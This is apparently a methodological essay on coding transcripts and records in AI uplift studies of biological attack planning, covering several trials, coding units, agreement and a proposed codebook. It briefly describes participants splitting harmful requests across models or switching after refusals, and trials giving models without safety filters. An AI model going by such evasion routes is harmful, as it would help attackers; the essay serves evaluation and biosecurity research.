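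Zhang and colleagues don't name the model that did the coding. They report no human check of its labels, even on a small sample, and give no figure for agreement. They cite an earlier study that found AI-assisted analysis sound, but that study doesn't validate the annotator on these texts and this codebook.

### Shortcuts and dead ends without a code

The study documents several scenario-specific shortcuts, though it has no code for them. A few participants found questions from two of the public task sets posted in full online, whereas an attacker with a real technical problem would have no answer key to find. The researchers ended data collection early for one set. For the other, which had fewer questions online, they asked participants not to look at the answers and trusted them to comply.

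One control participant said they focused on the answer choices rather than the scenario, because ruling out wrong answers was easier than finding the right one. A participant with AI asked it for facts that would eliminate options. Both approaches are sensible on a test, but real problems don't come with a list that contains the solution. The closest code is "Direct answer request", whose examples include pasting the answer choices into the AI. That code also covers anyone who asks for a solution, which an attacker could do too, so the 80.5 per cent figure includes both behaviour that would carry over to the real world and behaviour that would not.

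In the long virology problem, the researchers gave both arms the key published paper behind the task, so participants could read it instead of searching the literature. This was the only task set on which the treatment arm did not outscore the control arm (0.534 against 0.582). The researchers suspect that supplying the paper left less for the AI to add. That seems reasonable, although they also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions and had to drop three of ten marking criteria for one part. A shortcut open to both arms can hide uplift rather than inflate it, by giving the control arm what the AI would otherwise have provided.

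The study also has no code for dead ends, yet Zhang and colleagues write that plausible but wrong answers often deter people more than refusals do, and can send a user down unproductive paths. *Novice Uplift?* treats this as the study's most useful finding. It may well be true, but the study did not test deliberately misleading answers, and its codes do not record how long anyone pursued a wrong one, so it is better read as a proposal than as a finding.

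The same post makes a stronger criticism about the use of several models. Zhang and colleagues justify offering a choice of models partly on the grounds that an attacker could split a harmful request into harmless pieces and put them to different models. *Novice Uplift?* objects that they did not track whether participants did this or changed models after a refusal. Their paper reports each model's share of the messages, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 33.5 per cent, and codes participants' doubts about which model was right, but neither the shares nor the codes show who switched models, when or why. The platform's logs could probably show much of this, since the order of the queries would reveal when a participant put the same question to another model after a refusal.

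## Which records are coded, and in what units?

Scale AI and SecureBio coded participants' written reflections rather than their chat logs. Anyone coding attack plans must also choose which record to code and decide how much of it counts as one segment. Both decisions can change the results even when participants' behaviour stays the same.

### What each record contains

| Record | What a coder can learn from it | What it leaves out |
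|---|---|---|
| Chat log | What the participant asked, what the AI answered, and in what order | Other reading, and whether the participant followed the answer |
| Search history | Topics and pages, with times | Why the participant looked, and what they took from the page |
| Screen recording | What the participant opened, copied, checked or skipped | Reasons, and work away from the screen |
| Notes | Ideas considered and dropped | Anything that did not seem worth writing down |
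| Spoken commentary | Reasons at the moment of a decision | Thoughts the participant did not voice |
| Interview | Motives, and where an idea came from | Details that people forget or reinterpret once they know the outcome |
| Final plan | The work that graders scored | Abandoned work, and the source of each idea |

The chat log is the easiest of these to code, but it can mislead when read alone. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use an AI coding agent on 33 real software issues, and recorded their screens and speech. One developer overlooked a link in a long reply and searched the web for it. Someone coding only the chat log would see that the agent had supplied the link and would probably count that as help.

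The recordings also showed that developers examined the proposed edits after 67 per cent of the replies that changed code, and read the agent's explanations after 31 per cent. Recorded behaviour is better evidence of checking than what people remembered to write down. However, coding in this much detail is hard to scale up, so Kumar and colleagues accepted a small sample.

### The Los Alamos pilot

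The laboratory pilot with observation as a primary outcome was run at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day biological procedure with harmless materials. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group and three in the ChatGPT group finished. With groups this small, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about half the time.

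The researchers also recorded whether each person passed each day. Of the six first attempts that failed, five failed on the second day, which the final result alone would not have revealed. After second attempts, three people in the control arm and four in the treatment arm had completed all three days, but a laboratory test confirmed the product for only two and three of them. (The running text mentions one extra completion in the control arm, while the table lists two.)

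*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* uses this experience to argue for measuring many points along a task. It recommends designing stages that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one, and recording the number and type of mistakes at each. It also recommends documenting how people use the AI, ideally with several observers who take notes independently and describe behaviour without guessing what participants are thinking.

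An early version of the study, from the design phase, shows why observers are useful. It used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and the model often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The instruction looks clear in a chat log, and only someone who knows the equipment can tell that nobody could follow it.

Transcripts can also contain the researchers' own input. In the pilot, an expert helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by working with them on another prompt. A well-aimed query may therefore reflect the expert's thinking more than the participant's. A study that allows such help needs a dated list of interventions so that coders do not credit participants with the expert's planning.

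### Active Site's trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, from the research non-profit Active Site. In the trial, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The 76 people in the control arm had the internet, and the 77 in the treatment arm also had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was completing three core tasks that used low-risk materials and together resemble making a virus.

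Four people in the treatment arm (5.2 per cent) and five in the control arm (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a moderate uplift.

To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four tasks into steps, and found that completion rates were higher in the treatment arm for 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. In its own summary of the trial, Active Site reports 16 of 17. Neither source explains the difference, but the number of steps depends on where researchers divide the work. Both figures also look stronger than they are, because anyone who completes the fifth step has already completed the first four, so an early lead can carry through the whole list. The researchers' statistical model avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached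 in each task. Under that model, the probability that AI access helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

The trial collected chat logs, search histories, laboratory notebooks, surveys and data on computer use. From the transcripts, Hong and colleagues concluded that participants could get step-by-step instructions for one core task but often received wrong details for another, which required them to choose materials. Participants' requests for materials support this conclusion. People with AI submitted their first request sooner than the control arm, but submitted correct requests at about the same rate. The requests are fairly good evidence because both arms submitted them and each one is either correct or not.

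The reading of the transcripts is harder to assess because the methods section describes no codebook for them and no test of agreement between readers. Active Site does not appear to have published a separate analysis of its AI logs, although such an analysis could probably show much more about how people went wrong.

Even the simple counts are incomplete, because Hong and colleagues could not export files from Claude, Anthropic's model. They report that 40 per cent of the treatment arm never uploaded an image to an AI, but that figure includes anyone who uploaded images only to Claude. Claude accounted for about a quarter of the text that participants generated with the models.

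### An equivalent record for the control arm

The control arm has no chat log. If researchers code only chats, they will find every strategy in the treatment arm and none in the control arm, whatever people actually did. Suppose that the average participant in each arm pursues six strategies. Those with AI pursue four through the chat and two on the web, while those without it pursue all six on the web. The average number of strategies per participant then depends on the record:

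| Records coded | Treatment arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Chats only | 4 | 0 |
| Chats in the treatment arm, searches in the control arm | 4 | 6 |
| Chats and searches in both arms | 6 | 6 |

The first row suggests that every strategy came from the AI, and the second suggests that AI narrows people's thinking. Only the third row is right. A real study could run into this problem, because participants with AI in Active Site's trial made fewer web searches than the control arm.

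Even if searches are coded in both arms, the records still differ in quality. People often explain to a chatbot what they are trying to do, whereas a three-word search rarely reveals its purpose. Coders would have to guess more often in the control arm, or mark more of its segments as unclear.

The best remedy is a record that both arms produce in the same way. Researchers can record everyone's screen, save everyone's plan at fixed intervals, and ask everyone the same short questions at the same times about what they are trying to do, what they have dropped, and why. The questions should not mention AI, or the arms will again be answering different things. Being asked may make people reflect more, but it should do so in both arms. Comparisons between arms should use these shared records, and the chat log can show what the AI contributed within the treatment arm.

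### Compliance and skill with AI

Coders also need to know whether participants kept to the rules. If someone in the control arm gets an idea from a chatbot at home, it will appear in their notes the next day with no sign of its source. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers monitor compliance, for example by giving participants devices with monitoring software, and report their precautions and any notable breaches. The advice is provisional and appears in an appendix, because the standard's 28 formal criteria cover automated benchmarks, not uplift studies.

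Active Site took most of these precautions. It supplied the laptops, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and tracked computer use. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control arm said in the exit survey that they had occasionally used AI to help with the study. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions. This is a good reason to ask people directly as well as monitor them, since software on a study laptop can't detect what they do on their own phones.

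According to the same appendix, researchers should report participants' previous experience with AI and any training they received. Practitioners interviewed for the appendix had often seen participants use AI less than the researchers expected, and some had seen participants rely on AI so heavily that they neglected the web. Giving any training to both arms avoids the risk that only one arm learns something about the subject from it.

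Active Site gave all participants a four-hour course before assigning them to study arms. Their AI use still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. A transcript with no dead ends may therefore come from a skilled planner or from someone who hardly asked the AI anything. Researchers should report the number of exchanges as well as the share that received each code.

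### Queries, exchanges, episodes and plan steps

A segment can be a single query, an exchange (a query and its reply), an episode (all the work towards one goal), or everything that went into one step of the final plan.

Queries are the simplest unit because software can separate them. But counting queries gives more weight to people who write many short ones. Suppose two participants pursue the same dead end and do the same realistic planning about [STEP]. The first asks about the dead end in ten short queries and the second in one long query. Both use two queries for the realistic planning.

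| Measure | First participant | Second participant | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries about the dead end | 10 of 12 (83%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Episodes that were dead ends | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

If goal *i* took *nᵢ* queries, and *dᵢ* is 1 for a dead end and 0 otherwise, the share of queries spent on dead ends is:

share = Σ *nᵢdᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ*

Counting episodes sets every *n* to 1, so writing style no longer matters.

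Developers' prompting styles differ enough to distort analyses based on prompt counts. In the Microsoft study, developers who split an issue into parts used an average of 11.0 prompts per issue and succeeded on 83 per cent of issues, while those who handed over the whole issue at once used 7.0 and succeeded on 38 per cent. A count of prompts would therefore give extra weight to the more successful strategy. Kumar and colleagues analysed whether an activity occurred within a given prompt or issue, rather than its absolute count, because some participants repeated the same action at short intervals.

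Including the AI's reply with the query lets a coder see whether the participant or the AI introduced an idea. But a single exchange is too short to judge most dead ends. The first nine exchanges about an unworkable idea may look like competent planning, and the reason it can't work may emerge only in the tenth.

Plan steps have the opposite weakness, because they leave out everything that never reached the plan. Participants who recognise a dead end usually drop it. Coding by plan step would therefore capture mainly the dead ends that participants failed to recognise, and would miss the time they lost on abandoned work.

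Episodes are the best main unit for counting strategies, with the exchanges kept inside them for closer reading. However, a count of episodes gives five minutes' work the same weight as two days'. Weighting episodes by duration could correct for this, but durations are hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues did not analyse them because they had asked participants to think aloud, which can slow people down by different amounts. In Active Site's trial, people worked on several tasks in parallel, so the time between starting and finishing one task included work on others. Reporting the number of exchanges in each episode next to the count of episodes is safer.

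### Agreeing where an episode begins

Software can divide a log into queries, but not into episodes. A codebook might specify that a new episode begins when the participant takes up a different goal. Rephrasing a question or moving from the chat to the web would not start one, and returning to an earlier goal would resume the old episode. The codebook also has to define how broad a goal is, since both "plan the attack" and "check this number" could qualify. One workable rule is to count something as a goal if its success or failure would change a single step of the plan.

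Coders will still disagree, and researchers need to measure that disagreement before they compare codes. Suppose two coders read the same twelve exchanges:

| Coder | Exchanges 1–4 | Exchanges 5–8 | Exchanges 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (two episodes) | Realistic planning | Dead end | Same episode as 5–8 |
| B (three episodes) | Realistic planning | Dead end | Realistic planning |

Coder A has two labels and coder B has three, so they have no shared list of segments on which to calculate agreement. It is also unclear what they disagree about. B may have noticed a change of goal that A missed, in which case the boundary rule needs improving, or they may understand "dead end" differently, in which case the definition does.

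Researchers can test agreement on the boundaries alone by comparing the coders' decisions at the eleven gaps between the twelve exchanges. Both coders place a boundary after exchange 4, and only B places one after exchange 8. They agree on ten of the eleven gaps, or 91 per cent, but this overstates their agreement because most gaps are obviously not boundaries. Researchers should also report that the coders agree on one of the two gaps where either placed a boundary. Once the coders have settled the boundaries, they can label the same segments independently, and an agreement coefficient for the codes becomes meaningful.

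The Microsoft study did not test whether two researchers would divide a session into the same segments. One researcher divided a recorded session into time segments and coded them, and another then coded the same segments without seeing the first set of codes. The resulting coefficients, 0.92 and 0.89 for the study's two codebooks, are very high, but they measure agreement only on the codes. This matters less than it would in a study of attack planning, because most of the Microsoft results concern prompts and issues, which have clear boundaries.

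### Linking queries to the plan

Coding by episode does not by itself show which parts of the AI's advice affected the score. For that, researchers need to connect the episodes to the plan that graders marked. They can give every exchange, search and note a time and a number, save dated versions of the plan, and number its steps. For each episode, a coder then lists the steps that changed as a result and the evidence for the connection:

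| Episode | Records | Plan step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchanges 1–10 | [STEP 2] | The next saved version repeats wording from the AI's reply |
| 2 | Exchange 11 and three searches | None | The participant's notes explain why they dropped the idea |
| 3 | Five searches | [STEP 4] | The step changed soon after the participant opened a relevant page |

The evidence is strong in the first row but weak in the third, where the participant could have had the idea earlier or found it elsewhere. Coders should record the kind of evidence so that an analyst can check whether the results still hold without the weaker links. They should also keep episodes that led to no step, like the one in the second row, or the abandoned work will be lost again. An episode that changes several steps should still count as one strategy with several links.

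## What separates realistic planning, a dead end and a shortcut?

No published uplift study, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, appears to sort participants' work into realistic planning, dead ends and scenario-specific shortcuts. The definitions in the next table are therefore a proposal, based on problems in earlier uplift studies and on two decades of research into how pupils take shortcuts in teaching software.

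| Code | Definition | What to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic planning | Work that the attacker in the threat model would also need to do outside the exercise, and that could advance the plan | Sound work that relies on something only the exercise provides |
| Dead end | A line of work that the participant pursued in earnest but that could not advance the plan | A workable idea that the participant dropped |
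| Scenario-specific shortcut | A step whose progress or credit depends on a feature of the exercise that is absent outside it | Help from an AI model that the attacker could also use |
| Routine talk | Exchanges with no work on the plan, such as greetings, page layout and questions about the software | Brief remarks that change a step of the plan |
| Cannot be determined | The record or the threat model lacks a fact that the coder needs | Segments that are merely difficult to judge |

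Without the last two codes, coders would have to assign one of the main codes to a question about page layout, and guess when there wasn't enough evidence. Coders who choose "cannot be determined" should note which fact is missing. If the threat model doesn't cover a point, the researchers can settle it and the coder can go back to the segment. If the participant's reasons are missing from the record, it is usually too late to find them out.

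### What an attacker would do and what would work

Calling a plan "realistic" can mean that a real attacker would plausibly try it or that it would work. These judgements often differ because real attackers make mistakes. Mouton and colleagues mention Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic cult whose attempts to make biological weapons failed because it did not understand the organism it was using. They also cite the Global Terrorism Database, which lists 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 attacks over 50 years, or about 0.017 per cent (their report gives 0.0001 per cent). The median death toll in those 36 attacks was zero. The database covers only attacks that took place, so it leaves out groups that gave up at the planning stage.

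A dead end can therefore be entirely true to life. Combining the two judgements gives four possibilities:

| Would this attacker plausibly try it? | Could it work with the attacker's means? | Example | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Choosing a version of [STEP] that fits the budget | Realistic planning |
| Yes | No | Acting on a common but mistaken belief about [STEP] | Dead end |
| No | Yes | Choosing a workable method that a group with these beliefs would reject | Realistic planning, marked "out of character" |
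| No | No | Pursuing a mistaken theory that would occur only to an academic | Dead end, marked "out of character" |

The coder bases the main code only on whether the step could work, and records the attacker's likely behaviour as a separate mark. If "realistic" meant "true to life", an AI model that steered people away from typical blunders would reduce the share of work coded as realistic, even though it had made those people more dangerous.

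Judgements about what an attacker would do are also much less reliable. Mouton and colleagues warn that actual threats have often differed greatly from predicted ones. They acknowledge that their participants may have lacked the knowledge to imitate real attackers, a limitation that coders probably share.

### A decision procedure

Before coding starts, the researchers list everything in the exercise that helps participants and that the attacker in the threat model would not have. The list will usually include materials the instructions promise, documents the organisers hand out, help from staff, the marking rules and freedom from danger. It should also include any knowledge the participants have that the attacker would lack.

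Access to AI does not belong on the list of special features, because the study measures its effect. However, some trials provide models without safeguards. If the attacker in the threat model could get only the public version, any help that version would have refused is a special feature.

The coder then asks up to three questions about each segment:

1. Does the segment contain work on the plan? If not, it is routine talk.
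2. Would the step still bring progress or credit without the exercise's special features? If not, it is a shortcut.
3. Could the step advance the plan, given the attacker's resources? If so, it is realistic planning. If not, it is a dead end.

A coder who cannot answer one of these questions stops there and chooses "cannot be determined".

The second question applies only to steps that brought progress or credit in the exercise. Otherwise every dead end would count as a shortcut, since a step that achieves nothing in the exercise would also achieve nothing without its special features. To prevent this mistake, the codebook can require coders to name the feature that a shortcut depends on. A coder who cannot name one moves on to the third question.

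Asking about shortcuts before resources also matters. A coder who first asked whether the step could advance the plan might count a promised [RESOURCE] as one the attacker already had and label the step realistic.

Taking a feature away means replacing it with whatever the attacker would have instead. For example, Zhang and colleagues supplied a key paper for their virology task. An attacker without it would search for it, and might find it within an hour or not at all. If the paper is easy to find, most of the progress would remain, and reading it is realistic planning. If only a specialist would know where to look, the progress depended on the researchers' help.

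Exercises can also impose obstacles that a real attacker would not face. RAND limited its teams to sources in English and ruled out print materials and the dark web. If a participant abandons a sound idea because the rules forbid a printed source, the segment is realistic planning rather than a dead end, because the idea could advance the plan outside the exercise. The coder can mark it "blocked by the exercise". Many such marks would suggest that the study underestimates what people can do, with or without AI.

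### "Gaming the system" in tutoring software

Education researchers have been coding something very similar to a scenario-specific shortcut since 2004, when Baker, Corbett and colleagues published *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*. They studied 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who used a mathematics program that gave hints and feedback. Some pupils typed 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn until the program accepted an answer, or asked for hints until it gave them the answer. Baker and colleagues called this "gaming the system", defining it as getting correct answers and moving forward by exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help.

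Observers coded the behaviour live in the classroom. Each watched one pupil for 20 seconds, chose one of six codes and moved on to the next pupil. The codes were working on the tutor, talking about the subject, talking about something else, solitary activity such as reading a magazine, inactivity, and gaming. They fixed the order of pupils in advance so that they would not be drawn to the most dramatic behaviour. They made 563 observations, about eight per pupil.

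Gaming took up only 3 per cent of the time, but it was the only off-task behaviour significantly correlated with final test scores. The correlation was −0.38, and it was still −0.34 after Baker and colleagues controlled for pupils' prior knowledge and general achievement. Off-topic conversation took up 11 per cent of the time, but its correlation of −0.19 was not significant.

Comparing groups gives weaker evidence, though the difference looks more dramatic. The eight pupils who gamed most scored 44 per cent on the final test, while the 53 whom nobody saw gaming scored 78 per cent. But the eight had started with much lower scores, 8 per cent against 49. The 24 non-gaming pupils who had started equally low are a fairer comparison. They reached 68 per cent, but with so few pupils the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.10). The grouping was also rough, because a pupil seen gaming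 in just one of eight observations counted as a frequent gamer.

Later researchers coded log files instead. They cut the logs into short clips, which coders read with some information about context. For *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026), two researchers agreed on typical signs of gaming, such as hint abuse and systematic guessing, then separately coded 100 clips of eight actions each. They reached a kappa of 0.86, which is high agreement after correcting for chance. They labelled 39 of 117 clips as gaming.

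Coders can agree closely and still be wrong about what the behaviour means. *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations* (Huang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) applied 13 expert-developed rules for detecting gaming to an algebra tutor. The rules had predicted human labels well in earlier studies. In the new setting, however, pupils with more detected gaming did not learn less overall, and for a large proportion of pupils, more detected gaming went with more learning.

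Huang and colleagues suggest that coders usually see too little context. From a clip of five actions, coders cannot tell whether most pupils guess at that question, or whether this pupil later answers similar questions correctly. A pupil who clicks through every hint may be abusing the help or may want the full answer as a worked example. In an uplift study, a participant who asks the AI for a complete [STEP] might be copying it for marks or studying it to adapt it. This is another reason to code whole episodes, which can include what the participant did with the answer.

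The design of a task also affects how often people game it. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which features of the lessons explained 56 per cent of the variation in gaming, far more than differences between pupils had explained in any previous study. They therefore estimate a pupil's tendency to game by comparing the pupil with others in the same situation. That makes sense for describing people, but it would be a mistake for judging an uplift score, because a shortcut that everyone takes still raises everyone's marks. If most participants take the same shortcut, the researchers should change the exercise.

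*Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling* (2025) warns that data contaminated by gaming can make teaching look more effective than it is. Shortcuts could similarly inflate uplift if AI helps people find them. Education researchers can compare their codes with a later test of what pupils learned, but nobody carries out the attack in an uplift study, so the label "dead end" depends on expert judgement.

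Baker and colleagues also distinguish gaming, which exploits a loophole, from cheating, which breaks a rule. They point out that many people find it acceptable to use the structure of a high-stakes exam to guess better. The shortcut code covers both, as well as the innocent participant who accepts the promised [RESOURCE], so coders should mark whether the instructions offered the shortcut, the participant discovered it, or the rules forbade it. A neutral name for the code also helps. In *Gaming the System*, a later retrospective, Baker regrets having called gaming "off-task" in the 2004 title, because others kept citing it that way after he and his colleagues had abandoned the idea.

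### Failed exploration and hindsight

Suppose a participant asks whether [OPTION] fits the budget, learns that it does not, and drops it. This is realistic planning, because the participant's goal was to find out whether the option was affordable, and a real attacker would have to make the same check. If the participant had assumed that the option was affordable and spent a day designing [STEP] around it, the goal would have been a working design, and the segment would be a dead end.

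The participant may still learn something from a dead end. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which pupils who knew little about a step and kept trying wrong answers learned more than those who asked for help. Coders can record a lesson by linking the dead end to the later segment that applies the lesson, but they should keep the dead-end label. Almost any wasted effort teaches something, so if a lesson were enough to change the label, almost no segments would keep it.

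People sometimes abandon workable ideas because they run out of time or because the AI wrongly tells them that an idea won't work. Such a segment is realistic planning that stopped early, though hindsight, which also weakens RAND's reading of its logs, can make the idea look doomed. Labeling the segment a dead end would be a serious error in a study of AI, because the effect of the model's bad advice would be attributed to the participant's idea.

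Coders should also distinguish a dead end from poor reasoning, because an idea may be unworkable for a reason that no participant could have discovered in the time available. Researchers who want to assess how well participants reasoned with the information they had need a separate code for that.

The simplest protection is for coders to read each episode in full without seeing the final plan or its score. They can revise a label later if the rest of the record contains a relevant fact, but they should keep the original label alongside the new one and note why they changed it.

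Records that participants make as they work are also useful. Zhang and colleagues collected people's best guesses, confidence and continuing notes at regular intervals. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025), participants attacked a simulated company network and reported hourly on the techniques they intended to use and those they had carried out. Comparing the two lists, both written before participants knew how the exercise would end, would show which ideas they gave up. But reporting interrupts the work. Baker and colleagues observed pupils instead because they feared that repeated questionnaires would change both learning and behaviour.

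### Assumptions, false foundations and doubts about the premise

Outsourcing a difficult step, as one RAND team did, can receive any of four codes. It is realistic planning if the participant checked that such help exists and that the attacker could afford it, and a shortcut if the instructions guaranteed the help. If the participant merely assumed the help was available, the code depends on the threat model. The step is a dead end if the attacker described there could not get such help, and the code is "cannot be determined" if the threat model doesn't cover the matter.

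RAND's rule that plans could use resources the scenario "implied" makes coding harder, because two coders may reasonably disagree about what a scenario implies. Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by listing in the threat model what the attacker can buy, borrow or hire.

Sometimes a participant does competent work that depends on an earlier mistake, as another RAND team may have done. The coder should classify this work as realistic planning if most of it would still be useful after the mistake was corrected, and as a dead end if it would be useful only if the false assumption were true. Either way, the coder links the segment to the mistake so an analyst can see how much of the plan depended on it.

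Participants may also dispute the premise, as a third RAND team did. If the doubt leads to a more attainable aim or a changed step, the segment is realistic planning. A complaint to the organisers that the scenario is silly is routine talk. A segment that contains both counts as realistic planning.

### When participants know that nobody will carry out the plan

Volunteers will do a great deal simply because they are in an experiment. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) reports that acquaintances asked to do five push-ups typically replied "Why?" if they had agreed to do a favour and "Where?" if they had agreed to take part in an experiment. In another trial, Orne's laboratory gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Others kept working for hours even though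 a card told them to tear up every finished sheet. They said afterwards that they had thought it was an endurance test or something similar. These trials were informal, with three or four people in each group.

Orne argued that volunteers try to work out what a study is meant to show and then, largely without realising it, help to show it. He called the cues they use "demand characteristics", which include rumours, the setting, the instructions and the procedure. If the cues are too obvious, people may do the opposite of what they think is expected in an effort to be honest.

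His laboratory also tested how much effect cues alone could have. Volunteers spent four hours in a comfortable, well-lit room, without any sensory deprivation. One group had signed alarming release forms and had a red "panic button", while ten others had no button and were told they were only controls for a sensory deprivation experiment. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, and six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10 per cent level.

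In an uplift study, participants in the treatment arm know they have the AI and can guess that the researchers want to see whether it makes them more dangerous. They may use it more than an attacker would, or try to expose its faults. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these expectations could bias their results, because there is no placebo for an AI model. The time participants spend on a dead end is also weak evidence about real attackers, because volunteers may persist out of politeness, while attackers may persist out of conviction or give up when they run out of money.

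Participants also know that nobody will carry out the plan. They cannot be arrested, lose their savings or hurt anyone, so they may choose bold steps that would frighten a real group. They may also neglect concealment, although Mouton and colleagues quote research that describes the need to avoid police attention as a severe handicap for real attackers. A step is a shortcut if it succeeds only because nobody in the exercise is watching.

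Paying people for good plans might make them try as hard as an attacker would, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that bonuses can tempt participants to break the study's conditions. It also warns that participants who know each other may share information about the task. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, without performance incentives, and argued that this left little reason to cheat. Paying this way also gave participants less reason to keep checking doubtful answers.

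It is hard to predict whether supervision would make shortcuts more or less common. Baker recalls a colleague whose pupils stopped gaming in the laboratory as soon as she told them to. In classrooms, pupils typically started again once the teacher walked away. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a closely supervised pilot could miss shortcuts that appear when participants work alone for several weeks.

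Writing to please the graders is probably the form of demand that coders will see most often. A participant who knows the rubric may add a paragraph under every heading. Such a paragraph is realistic planning if the participant uses it to decide something the attacker would also have to decide, even if they wrote it for the marks, and a shortcut if it only restates the plan in the rubric's wording. Coders can tell which it is by asking whether someone following the plan would do anything differently after reading the paragraph.

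Orne's methods for detecting demand characteristics are easy to adapt. One is to interview subjects afterwards, first asking what they think the study is about and encouraging them to guess if they say they don't know. He noticed that experimenters and subjects often share a "pact of ignorance", because a subject who has seen through the study may have to be excluded from it. He therefore recommended using an interviewer who does not know how the subject behaved.

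Researchers can also explain the whole procedure to people who resemble the participants but will not take part, show them the materials, and ask what they think the researchers hope to find. In an uplift study, the researchers could ask these people how they would get a high mark with the least work. Their answers would give the researchers a list of likely shortcuts, some of which could be removed before the trial began.

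### A coded transcript

In this invented example, the attacker in the threat model is a group of three people with a small budget and no specialist training. Under the instructions, any team that requests [RESOURCE] will receive it. Participants can see the headings of the marking rubric, and the rules forbid printed sources. Each segment is an episode.

| Segment | What the participant does | Code | Reason |
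|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how to save the conversation and change the layout | Routine talk | No step of the plan is at stake |
| 2 | Asks which stages the plan needs and puts them in order | Realistic planning | The attacker would also need a workable order |
| 3 | Asks whether [OPTION A] for [STEP 1] fits the budget, learns that it doesn't, and drops it | Realistic planning | The goal was to check the cost, and the check succeeded |
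| 4 | Spends nine exchanges designing [STEP 1] around [OPTION B], which cannot work | Dead end | The design could not advance the plan, and no feature of the exercise rescues it |
| 5 | Requests [RESOURCE] and builds [STEP 2] around it | Shortcut, offered by the instructions | The attacker could not obtain it by asking |
| 6 | Gives [STEP 3] to a hired specialist without saying how the group would find one | Cannot be determined | The threat model does not say whether such help is available |
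| 7 | Divides the work on [STEP 4] among the three members, assuming that [OPTION B] works | Realistic planning, linked to segment 4 | The same division would suit a workable option |
| 8 | Doubts that the group can achieve its aim, chooses a lesser one and rewrites [STEP 4] | Realistic planning | The doubt changes the plan |
| 9 | Asks the AI for a paragraph under each rubric heading, with no change to any step | Shortcut, discovered by the participant | The text could earn marks but would change nothing that the attacker does |
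| 10 | Looks for a detail of [STEP 2], finds that it is only in print, and gives up | Realistic planning, marked "blocked by the exercise" | An attacker could consult the printed source |

In segment 4, the participant never discovers the problem with [OPTION B], so the transcript shows no failure. The label depends entirely on whether the coder knows, or finds out, that the option cannot work.

The code for segment 6 could change once the researchers decide whether a group like this could find and afford the specialist. If it could, the segment is realistic planning, and if not, it is a dead end. The researchers should decide this without looking at which arm the participant was in, or they could unintentionally bias the comparison.

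Eight of the ten segments received one of the three main codes, and five of those eight (63 per cent) are realistic planning. A stricter codebook could define a dead end to include every failed option, everything built on a mistake and every abandoned search. Segments 3, 7 and 10 would then become dead ends, and realistic planning would fall to two of the eight (25 per cent), although the participant did the same things. Shares from two studies are comparable only if both used the same rules for such cases. Readers can check this only if both codebooks are public.

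## Should domain experts or generalists assign the codes?

Domain experts have professional knowledge of the subject of the attack scenario, which generalists trained in the codebook lack. This knowledge would help with the invented transcript, where a coder who doesn't know that [OPTION B] is unworkable would probably label the nine exchanges about it realistic planning. But a label usually depends on several judgements, and knowing the subject helps with only some of them.

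### Four judgements behind a label

| Judgement | Example | What the coder needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| What the participant did | Did they ask for an explanation or for a finished answer? | The codebook, since the text shows the rest |
| Whether the path could work | Could [OPTION B] achieve [STEP 1] with this budget? | The technical subject, such as biology or security |
| Whether the attacker would choose it | Would a group with these beliefs consider [OPTION B]? | How past attackers behaved |
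| Whether the step exploits the exercise | Would anyone outside the exercise hand over [RESOURCE]? | The study's instructions, handouts and marking rules |

No single expert is likely to be good at all four. A virologist may know at once that a technique would fail but know little about how extremist groups make decisions, and a terrorism researcher may have the opposite strengths. The person who designed the exercise knows its loopholes best, but also knows what the study is meant to find. RAND partly recognised this problem when it had biology and security specialists grade each plan in their own fields.

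### Evidence from medical simulations

Medical schools test trainees on simulated patients and procedures, and researchers have long compared ways of marking these tests. Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgical residents at eight stations, each with a 15-minute simulated operation. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist for the task and then gave an overall rating, while a second surgeon gave only an overall rating.

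The overall ratings were more consistent from station to station than the checklist scores, with reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.85 compared with 0.79. They also reflected residents' experience better. Checklist scores explained 58 per cent of the variation in level of training, and adding the same surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71 per cent. The surgeons evidently noticed things that the checklist left out, so there is good reason to let expert coders write comments as well as tick boxes. But every marker was a surgeon, so the study can't show whether experts mark better than other people.

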